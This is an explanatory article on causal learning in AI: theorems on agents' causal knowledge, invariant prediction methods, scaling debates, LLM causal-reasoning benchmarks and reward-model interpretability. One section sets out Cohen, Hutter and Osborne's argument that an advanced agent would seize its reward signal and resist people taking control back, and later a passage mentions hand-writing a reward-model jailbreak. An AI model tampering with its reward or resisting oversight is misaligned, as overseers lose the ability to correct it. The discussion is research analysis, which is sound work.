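A local intervention changes a variable's value without regard to the other variables, for example by fixing it or swapping yes and no. The agent may be told which intervention has occurred. This strengthens the result, because an agent that needs particular knowledge even with that help would also need that knowledge without the help.

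For almost all such environments, the agent's decisions determine approximate probabilities $P'$ for each relevant variable given its direct causes, with

$$\big|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)\big| \le \gamma(\delta).$$

The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small.

The sprinkler example shows how decisions can reveal causes. An agent gets 1 point for wearing boots when the pavement is wet or ordinary shoes when it is dry, and otherwise nothing. Suppose somebody turns the sprinkler on with probability $q$ and otherwise dries the pavement. If the agent is optimal and switches to boots when $q$ passes 0.625, the chance of wet pavement must be exactly one half at that point. So

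$$0.625 \times P(\text{wet} \mid do(\text{sprinkler on})) = 0.5,$$

and turning the sprinkler on makes the pavement wet 80% of the time. A similar test, in which somebody turns the sprinkler off with probability $q$ and otherwise wets the pavement, gives the chance of wetness with the sprinkler off. If the two figures differ, the sprinkler affects the pavement. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch slightly early or late, so the first figure could be anywhere from 78.4% to 81.6%. Effects smaller than such errors can go undetected.

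"Almost all" excludes cases such as those where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Optimal decisions under enough interventions almost always determine the effects of interventions, whereas the causal hierarchy theorem shows that observational data almost never do.

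The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit both $X$ causing $Y$ and $Y$ causing $X$, the theorem implies that no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these changes. It also shows that somebody could reconstruct a graph from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent stores anything resembling one. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent handles the full range of interventions, which no real agent is likely to do. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

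They also expected the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by the words "even under mediation" in its title, makes this extension. Related work includes *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which looks for further theorems about what an agent must have learned to decide well under uncertainty.

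### Does reward follow the world or the signal?

A good causal model can lead an agent away from the intended goal. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. In normal operation, the hypothesis that reward follows the number on the box fits all the data just as well as the hypothesis that it follows whatever the camera sees.

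Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would act on the second hypothesis. Their argument relies on several premises:

1. The agent can think of both hypotheses, and plans ahead well enough to run a test when the likely benefit exceeds the cost.
2. It does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
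3. The test is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
4. The agent has enough possible actions that some of them would give it control over the signal.
5. It can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent could hold a card with the number 1 in front of the camera. The agent has 1,000 steps left and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If that hypothesis is true, the card adds 0.4 to the reward at every step, so the expected gain from trying it is about 4. The agent risks at most one step's reward by trying. Once the card is in place, the reward rises to 1 and the agent learns that the camera hypothesis is true. No test could support the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis, because the agent only ever receives the camera's signal.

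Unlike the CoinRun agents, which mistook a correlate of reward for its cause, this agent correctly identifies the signal as the direct cause of its reward. The state of the world affects that reward only through the signal, so better experiments would make the problem worse. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent that controlled its reward would still have reason to prevent anyone from taking that control away.

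One objection is that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the resulting policy may pursue something else that was correlated with reward during training, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran to the right. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to every system trained by reinforcement, but it has less force against the agents that Cohen and colleagues analyse, which explicitly predict their future reward and choose actions to maximise it.

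The second premise is also open to doubt. If the agent gave the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a million, the expected gain from the card would be 0.0004, and the test would not be worth a step. Nobody has shown whether ordinary training creates such a strong bias. The fourth premise depends on how developers use the agent. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the premise fails for simple systems with restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible.

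Developers could also build agents that do not meet the premises. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to do this and their concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only its immediate reward, so in the example the card would be worth 0.004 to it. An imitator does not maximise reward, but it faces the problems of causal confusion and hidden information described above. Other approaches make the agent avoid risk or have it infer the goal from human behaviour.

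Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose that an agent should judge future outcomes by its current reward function. If it considered reprogramming that function to return the maximum, it would judge the result by the existing version, which assigns no extra reward for the change. This removes the incentive to alter the function. But putting the card in front of the camera changes only the function's input, so preventing that requires a further safeguard.

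## Several environments, and whether more data is enough

A developer who cannot run experiments may still have data from several environments, meaning settings with different conditions, such as two websites, two years or two groups of raters. Differences between environments can partly replace an experiment, because a cause usually keeps its relation to the outcome when conditions change, while a spurious correlate often does not.

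### Why a cause keeps its relation to the outcome

The raters in the earlier example respond only to care, giving high marks to 80% of answers from careful writers and 30% of answers from careless writers. On the first website, as before, half of the writers are careful. Careful writers write long answers 80% of the time, and careless writers do so 20% of the time. A second website has the same raters, but 70% of its writers are careful, and both groups write long answers half the time.

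| What the analyst knows about an answer | High marks on the first website | High marks on the second website |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 65% |
| Its length | 70% if long, 40% if short | 65% either way |
| The writer's care | 80% if careful, 30% if careless | 80% if careful, 30% if careless |
| Both | 80% if careful, 30% if careless, whatever the length | 80% if careful, 30% if careless, whatever the length |

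Care affects marks through a single mechanism, the raters' judgement, which is the same on both websites. Length does not itself affect the marks, and its correlation with them depends on what share of the long and short answers comes from careful writers. That share varies with who writes for the website and with their habits. The relation between marks and their effects is unstable for a similar reason. If a website shows highly rated answers to more readers, the relation between marks and views changes whenever the website changes its ranking rule.

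### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this observation into a procedure for finding the direct causes of an outcome $Y$:

1. For every set $S$ of recorded features, test whether the distribution of $Y$ given $S$ is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report the features that belong to every set kept.

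The two sets that pass in the table are care alone and care together with length. Care is the only feature in both, so the procedure returns care.

Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes and $\hat S$ the set that the procedure reports. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because $S^*$ is stable, so the procedure keeps it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When $S^*$ is kept, every feature the procedure reports must belong to it. With 20 features there are over a million sets to test, but the guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$. Mistakenly keeping other sets can only shorten the list of reported features. Combining the confidence intervals from all the kept sets also gives a range for the size of each effect, valid with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

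The guarantee requires that $Y$ respond to its direct causes in the same way in every environment, but it doesn't require faithfulness or knowing what changed between the environments. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable confounds the outcome. If nobody had recorded care in the example, both remaining sets (no features, and length alone) would fail, which would at least be a sign that an assumption was wrong.

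Because of this caution, the procedure often reports nothing. With one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and no causes are listed. The same happens with two environments that are too similar. If half of the writers on the second website were careful, as on the first, 55% of answers on each site would get high marks. The empty set would pass, and the procedure would not report care. More environments can add causes to the list, given enough data in each. Pooling two environments into one makes the tests more sensitive but can remove causes from the list.

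Peters and colleagues illustrate the tests with yeast genes. The activity of one gene varied more in experiments that disabled other genes than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene alone is therefore a stable set, and the procedure can report only that gene or nothing.

For reward models, environments with different writers or topics but the same raters fit the assumption better than environments with different raters. Jargon, for example, may affect the ratings of both medical experts and other users, but in different ways, so comparing the two groups could lead a developer to reject a genuine cause.

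### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every set of features requires a list of features, but a text or an image arrives as words or pixels. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable features during training. A function $\varphi$ turns the input into features, and a second function $w$ turns the features into a prediction. With $\mathcal{L}_e$ as the average error in environment $e$, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective as

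$$\min_{\varphi,\, w} \sum_e \mathcal{L}_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} \mathcal{L}_e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \text{ for every } e.$$

Without the constraint, this is ordinary empirical risk minimisation on all the environments together. The constraint requires the same $w$ to make the best use of the features in each environment separately. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls the resulting $w \circ \varphi$ an invariant predictor. If $\varphi$ extracts care, the rule "80% if careful, 30% if careless" is best on both websites. If $\varphi$ extracts only length, the best rule differs between the websites, so no $w$ satisfies the constraint.

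Invariant risk minimisation can use a spurious correlate that invariant causal prediction would leave out. Suppose that on both websites 90% of answers with high marks get many views, and 10% of the others do. A careful writer's answer then has a 97% chance of a high mark if it got many views and 31% if it got few. These figures are the same on both websites, so a predictor that uses care and views satisfies the constraint. Invariant risk minimisation selects it because it has a lower error than one that uses care alone. But on a third website that shows answers to readers at random, both figures should be 80%. Invariant causal prediction would report only care, because predictions from care alone are also stable across the two websites.

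The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so developers replace it with a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the usual version for a predictor $h$:

$$\sum_e \Big[\mathcal{L}_e(h) + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{t \mid t=1}\,\mathcal{L}_e(t \cdot h)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term multiplies all predictions by a number $t$ and measures whether moving $t$ slightly away from 1 would lower the error in that environment. If the error is squared error, the term is zero when

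$$E_e[hY] = E_e[h^2].$$

The penalty imposes one equation per environment. A linear predictor with 50 features has 50 weights, so with two environments, many combinations of weights usually satisfy both equations. Some of these combinations rely on spurious correlates, and training selects whichever combination has the lowest error. A theorem supports the method for linear classifiers under certain technical assumptions, but with few environments and many correlates, the penalty rules out few combinations.

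Neural networks can satisfy the penalty in another way. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero because the penalty only measures behaviour on the training data. In a new environment far from the training ones, it makes much the same mistakes as the ordinarily trained predictor.

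Results are mixed on a standard test with coloured handwritten digits, in which colour is a misleading clue. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports the average errors (log loss) below for two versions of the test. A model that gives each of two labels a 50% chance has an error of 0.69.

| Training method | Version A, training | Version A, test | Version B, training | Version B, test |
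|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, first variant | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, second variant | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| The paper's own method, better variant | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Reference predictor ("oracle") | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Ordinary training did worse than guessing on the test data. The first variant of invariant risk minimisation avoided this, but its errors match those of a model that always gives each label a probability of 50%. If both labels are equally common in every environment, such a model satisfies the constraint perfectly, much as the empty set can pass every test in the earlier procedure. The second variant helped in version B, though its test error was still about twice the reference predictor's. The paper's own method came closer to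 the reference, so data from several environments can be useful even where invariant risk minimisation uses them poorly.

### Why the labels matter

These methods require knowing which environment each record came from. Suppose raters approve half of all answers, and an analyst records whether each answer cites sources and whether it is polite. Each feature matches approval in 75% of cases, meaning it is present in an approved answer or absent from a rejected one. Whether one feature matches is independent of whether the other does. Half the records come from one website and half from another, but nobody noted which records came from which site.

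In one possible world, citations agree with approval 75% of the time on both websites, while politeness agrees with it 90% of the time on one website and 60% on the other. In another possible world, the two features' figures are swapped. The pooled records have the same distribution in both worlds, but the stable feature is citations in the first and politeness in the second. No method can therefore identify the stable feature from the pooled records, however many records there are.

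Some methods nevertheless try to infer the environment labels. *Conformal Inference for Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) describes one that divides a dataset into groups that maximize the penalty, so that unstable features stand out. In this example, it could equally well find groups in which politeness looks unstable or groups in which citations do. Choosing between them requires information that the pooled records don't contain.

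Peters and colleagues show that an analyst can create environments by splitting a single dataset on any recorded variable that the outcome does not affect, such as the date on which somebody wrote an answer. Their guarantee still holds, although such a split may not reveal any causes. Splitting by an effect of the outcome is a mistake, because it can make a real cause look unstable. In the earlier example with views, a careless writer's answer has a 79% chance of a high mark among answers with many views and a 5% chance among those with few. Splitting by views would therefore make the relation between care and marks look unstable, even though care is the only cause of the marks. An automatic method that uses the outcome to form groups can make the same mistake.

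### The argument that scaling is not enough

In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers argued that causal confusion might persist however far developers scale up offline training, meaning training on a fixed dataset. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers train large models by minimising average error on a fixed dataset.
2. The dataset omits some causes, and those causes are more common in some places than in others.
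3. The relation between the recorded variables therefore varies from place to place, so no single prediction is right everywhere.
4. Developers then use the model to act, which creates situations unlike those in the dataset.

Their example is a model that sees whether people wear shorts and buy ice cream, but not the weather. Suppose that on sunny days each has a probability of 0.8, that on other days each has a probability of 0.1, and that the two are independent given the weather. If $q$ is the share of sunny days,

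$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = \frac{0.64\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)}{0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}.$$

| Sunny days | People who buy ice cream | Of those who chose to wear shorts | If somebody made everyone wear shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 43% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% | 72% | 45% |
| 90% | 73% | 79% | 73% |

A model trained on equal amounts of data from three such towns predicts 72% for anyone in shorts, which is 29 points too high in the cloudiest town. More data in the same proportions would only make the 72% estimate more precise. Data from a fourth town would change the average without making it right in the other three.

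Knowing the town's name would correct a poor prediction for that town, but not the belief that wearing shorts makes people buy ice cream. Within the cloudiest town, people in shorts do buy ice cream more often than others. Comparing towns naively would make this error worse, because the share of people in shorts matches the share who buy ice cream (17%, 45% and 73%), so each extra person in shorts seems to bring one extra ice cream purchase. The towns are not a valid instrument, because they also affect ice cream purchases through the weather.

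The fourth step can happen without a change of place. A language model learns to continue text written by people, who often knew more than the text reveals. When the model writes, it also continues its own words. If it makes a mistake, it may carry on as though a knowledgeable author had written the mistake, much as the driving policy treated its own brake light as a sign of what an expert driver had seen.

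### Three replies

**Text contains causal knowledge.** Training text includes explanations, reports of experiments and textbooks on causal inference. People also learn most of their science from reading, not from running trials. A large model's training data may well include the statement that shorts do not cause ice cream sales. On this view, the data are not purely observational. This is the strongest of the three replies for language models, and Lampinen and colleagues' experiments support it, since their agents learned to experiment from recordings of other people's interventions.

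A model that learns a causal fact from text may repeat it when asked and still rely on a correlation when it acts. Text also contains only what people have found out and written down, so general knowledge of causal inference is not enough to determine why the raters in a company's new dataset prefer long answers.

A network may infer a hidden variable, such as the weather, from other clues, but one clue is not enough. Suppose the records also show whether each person bought sunscreen, which 90% do on sunny days and 10% on other days. Among people in shorts who bought sunscreen, the share who buy ice cream ranges only from 72% to 80% across the three towns. Among people in shorts who didn't buy sunscreen, it ranges from 16% to 72%, which is wider than before.

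With many clues, such as what dozens of other people wore that day, the weather is practically certain. The right prediction is then 80% on sunny days and 10% on others in every town, and shorts no longer affect it. The researchers who made the original argument replied that, without labels or experiments, a model cannot confirm that it has inferred the right hidden variable. Accurate prediction may not require that confirmation, as long as the clues make the weather clear. When they do not, shorts still carry some information about the weather, and ordinary training makes the prediction depend on them, as it did with length when the reward model measured quality with error.

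Training rewards a model for describing its data compactly, and a few causes may give a shorter description than the many separate correlations they produce. In the towns example, describing how often shorts and ice cream appear, separately and together, takes three numbers per town. Describing them through the weather takes one number per town, the share of sunny days, plus four numbers that are the same for every town. For 100 towns, that is 104 numbers instead of 300.

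The advantage of learning causal structure comes from having data from many environments and being able to tell them apart, which large collections of text may allow. In a single environment the advantage can disappear, because Markov equivalent graphs can describe the same data equally well. A model can also learn the causal structure and still keep the spurious correlations, since both help it predict.

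The replies weaken the argument without refuting it. Their reasons for expecting scale to help apply only where the data contain clues to the hidden cause or statements about it.

### Scaling up imitation

Experiments on imitation test part of this claim. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained policies to play 3D video games from over 8,300 hours of recorded human play. They started with a small version of the braking problem. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random inputs. As in the earlier example, the light nearly always agrees with the right action. The researchers measured

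$$c = \log P(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light, no obstacle}),$$

which grows as the network learns to respond to the obstacle and not the light. All the networks with nonlinear layers approached the right policy, and deeper ones did so faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule could solve the problem.

In this problem, the cause is one of the inputs, and the light does not match the presence of an obstacle whenever one appears or disappears. More data therefore contains more of these informative cases. The 2022 argument is about data that does not include the cause, so this experiment does not test that argument.

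For the full games, Yue and colleagues gave the policies the player's earlier actions as well as the images. They replaced some of the images with images from other scenes of the same game and measured how much the predicted action changed. This score generally rose with model size (from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters) and with the amount of data, except when there was very little data. The largest model also played best by several measures, including blind comparisons by the researchers.

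By this score, larger policies rely less on copying previous actions, which is an improvement. But the score does not measure whether they rely on the right part of the image. A policy that brakes in response to a dashboard light could score well, because the light is also part of the image. The score also kept rising when models had begun to overfit, and the researchers note that reliance on images and good generalisation do not always go together. The data were also not wholly passive. When a trained policy got stuck, a person took over and steered it back, and these corrections made up less than 1% of the annotated dataset.

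More data also brought diminishing returns. For the largest model, the test loss with $D$ training frames followed

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}.$$

Under this formula, halving the part of the loss that data can remove takes about 19 times as much data.

### Language models and causal inference from correlations

Corr2Cause, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether language models can reason from correlations to causes. Each question lists which variables in a closed system correlate and which are independent, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. For example, if $A$ and $C$ are independent and each correlates with $B$, it follows that $A$ causes $B$. If instead $A$ and $C$ correlate but are independent given $B$, that claim doesn't follow, because $C$ could cause $B$ and $B$ cause $A$, or $B$ could cause both. The variables have no meaningful names,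 so the model can't rely on remembered facts.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) summarise the earlier results in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. Seventeen language models performed close to chance, and GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100 (F1 measures how well a model finds the correct claims without accepting false ones). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on over 200,000 such questions reached 92.0. But trained models did much worse when the variables were renamed or the question was rephrased, which suggests that they had learned features of the wording.

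Roy and Parbhoo claim that such failures are unavoidable. Their theorem concerns a model that scores each input by multiplying a fixed set of features by weights, where the weights have total size at most $B$ and the features at most $\kappa$. If two inputs have a similarity of at least $1-\delta$, their scores satisfy

$$s(x, y^+) - s(x, y^-) \le B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.0002$, the gap is at most 2% of the largest possible score. The paper argues that questions about large graphs can differ by only a few words, so that $\delta$ shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows.

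The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It limits how far apart two scores can be, and a model needs only a small gap in the right direction to choose the right answer. It also applies only to "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features hardly change. The paper acknowledges that networks trained in other ways can learn new features, and leaves open whether that would remove the obstacle. Its main example is also mistaken. The paper says that a chain and a fork give identical premises but require opposite answers, but the two are Markov equivalent, so the right answer to a Corr2Cause question is the same for both.

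The proposed remedy is to leave the language model unchanged and ask it many small questions, such as whether $V_j$ changes when somebody sets $V_i$. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. On Corr2Cause, this raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2. Dividing the task into steps evidently helps, and Roy and Parbhoo also cite work in which models did better when prompts led them through the PC algorithm, although the models still made the causal judgement themselves.

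But the small questions are not interventions, because nobody sets a variable in a real system. The answers can contain only what the model infers from the premises or already knows. The convergence proof assumes that the model answers each question correctly more than half of the time, but that accuracy is the hard thing to achieve when the premises leave the answer open. The proof's formula also gives implausible figures. With eight candidate graphs and an error rate of 10%, as in the experiments, the required number of questions comes out as one, but one yes-or-no answer generally cannot single out one graph in eight.

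The paper's larger test, with 7 to 24 variables, is also inconclusive. Every correct answer is "no", so a program that always output "no" would score 100%. A trained model's accuracy fell to 35.1% on the largest graphs, while the new method reached 79.8%. Because these figures measure only how often each method outputs "no", they do not show how well it recognises a causal claim that does follow.

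### Training on interventions

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether adding interventional data to the training set teaches language models the direction of causation in small artificial worlds. A model with about a billion parameters, trained on contexts that mixed types of evidence, got the direction backwards in 14 of 44 worlds. A matched model trained without the mixed contexts did so in 3 of 50. The two models were right at similar rates, in 12 of 44 and 14 of 50 worlds. In most of the remaining worlds, their answers showed no clear direction.

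The mixed-context model with 25 million parameters reversed 19 of 50 worlds (38%), and making it roughly 40 times larger lowered the rate only to 32%. The larger model mostly reversed different worlds, with about as much overlap as chance would produce. Increasing the size did not remove the tendency, though these models are still very small by current standards.

Letting a model choose its own interventions does not guarantee that it will find the causal structure. *CausaLab* (2026) gives language models simulated systems to investigate. Even with three or four variables, models often completed the prediction task even though more than one causal model still fit the evidence from their interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not apply to these successes because it requires low regret under many changes, which a single prediction task does not test.

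*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) identifies data supply as the main constraint. Real interventions are few and expensive, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same case under other conditions. Simulators can produce unlimited examples of interventions and counterfactuals, but only for systems whose mechanisms someone has already specified.

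## Inspecting which features a trained model uses

Anyone with access to a reward model can experiment on it by changing one word of an answer and scoring it again, or by overwriting the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Only the text and the network's weights determine the score, so no hidden common cause can affect both the edit and the result. Observing the activations without changing them provides weaker evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's hierarchy to argue that such observations establish only associations with the model's behaviour.

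However, these experiments measure only the model's score. If adding a paragraph of padding raises the score by two points, the result is the same whether readers like padding or hate it. To find out whether the model is wrong, a developer has to show the edited answers to raters or already know something about what readers want.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a chosen attribute, such as length or sentiment, affects a reward model's score. Comparing average scores for answers with and without the attribute is confounded. If negative reviews contain more typos, for example, the comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. Asking a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only the attribute, is also unreliable, because GPT-4o, the model used in the paper, nearly always corrected typos too, even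 when told to change nothing else.

They demonstrated the problem with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | Yes | No | −5.6 |

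Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Neither rewrite contains typos, so the comparison between them correctly shows no effect.

RATE makes the second comparison for every answer and averages the results. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, where 1 means present and 0 absent. If $y$ has the attribute, its contribution is

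$$r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

and if it lacks the attribute, the contribution is

$$r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum $g(W, Z) + h(\xi)$, where $W$ is the attribute, $Z$ is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and $\xi$ is everything that it may change by accident. The other is that the accidental changes have the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. If the two rewrites have accidental features $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the difference between their scores is

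$$g(1,Z) - g(0,Z) + h(\xi_2) - h(\xi_1),$$

and the last two terms cancel on average.

Accidental changes don't cancel if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds 80 words whenever it makes an answer more helpful and cuts 80 words whenever it makes one less helpful. The two rewrites then always differ in length as well as helpfulness, and RATE counts any reward for length as a reward for helpfulness. Rewriting twice therefore cancels the effect of changes such as corrected typos, but it cannot separate attributes that the rewriter always changes together. Reber and colleagues recommend checking the rewrites by reading them, and they acknowledge that judging their quality is subjective.

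In the vowel experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the share of misspelt words grew, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages became increasingly negative. The method is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

On leading reward models, comparing simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of evaluations that compare averages. One of the models was designed to correct several biases of another, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, it reduced length bias less than the averages suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

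### Testing explanations in both directions

RATE requires the analyst to choose an attribute. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model suggest why a reward model scored one answer above another. They test each explanation by adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

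Requiring both results partly protects against imperfect rewriting. If the rewriter corrects typos in every text it edits, the corrections could make the first edit succeed by accident, but they would work against the second.

Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. He et al. then trained smaller language models to prefer suggestions that had passed, which raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48%. The edits may have caused some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of a score is still weak evidence of what produced it.

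The researchers also used the explanations to repair reward models. They picked out behaviours that seemed unrelated to answer quality, added them to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to still prefer the better answer. To decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality, they had to make a judgement about the true reward, which they could not have made by experimenting on the reward model.

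### Finding features that nobody listed

A sparse autoencoder can suggest features without being given a list of candidates. It is a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers, such as a model's activations, as a combination of a few features from a larger pool. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the training objective, which penalises both errors in reconstructing the input and the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common.

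Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven datasets of human preferences in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), took the difference between the two answers in each pair, and trained an autoencoder on these differences. This produced 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair. One language model described each feature, and another checked the description against 300 further pairs. The researchers kept only descriptions that correlated significantly with the feature.

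They then estimated how each feature $z_j$ related to people's choices, holding the difference in length $\ell$ fixed:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
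| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10% |

Movva and colleagues checked the features in three ways. The features predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Some raters had written reasons for their choices, and 60.4% of these matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed the 47 features that significantly predicted preferences and judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

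These checks show that the features are meaningful and predictive, but not that they caused the choices, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure of this. In the sustainability result, for example, raters were probably penalising irrelevance, because the researchers found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters in that dataset described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these data might still penalise the topic where it is relevant.

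In LMArena, people often preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused. In an experiment, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. This is good evidence that the original labels on those pairs had made the reward model unsafe. But the raters apparently meant their choices, so reversing the labels replaced their judgement with the researchers' own.

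Automatic searches can also miss features. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting predicted preferences in a benchmark for reward models, without being told to look for them. But in one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. That part may have had no superficial clues, or only clues that the candidates could not express.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models as well as to preference data. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the features that most raise and lower the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, and uses them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. Other work reports only correlations. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls a feature positive or negative depending on whether its activity correlates with human preferences. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders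 and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes features for mathematical symbols and procedural language, but does not claim that they cause the model's reasoning.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) changes a reward model's activations while it scores answers. It selects individual neurons whose activity correlates with a known bias, such as length, and tries to cancel their effect on the comparison between two answers. Because the selection relies on correlation, a neuron that tracks length may also carry information about coverage.

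### Features that a model contains but does not use

Finding a feature inside a network does not show that the network's output depends on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The garment determined the correct label, but in the training images the digit always matched the garment. On test images where the two conflicted, accuracy fell to 0%, so the networks relied entirely on the digit. Yet a simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could identify the garment with high accuracy. An analyst who found this garment information might have wrongly concluded that the networks used it.

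The same result suggests a way to repair such a network. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of its internal features. Kirichenko and colleagues replace only this layer, training a new one on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

The earlier example in which quality $C$ always equals length $L$ shows why this can work. The true reward is $2C$, but a training method that penalises large weights learns $C + L$. If the developer refits the two weights on a few accurately scored answers in which quality and length vary separately, the weights become 2 for quality and 0 for length. This works only if the network's internal features already represent quality, because no weight on length alone would recover the true reward.

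In one test, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images. In the others, the spurious features were gender when predicting hair colour, negation words when predicting whether two sentences contradict each other, and mentions of groups such as religions when predicting whether a comment is toxic. The table compares each model's average accuracy with its accuracy on the group of cases where it did worst.

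| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
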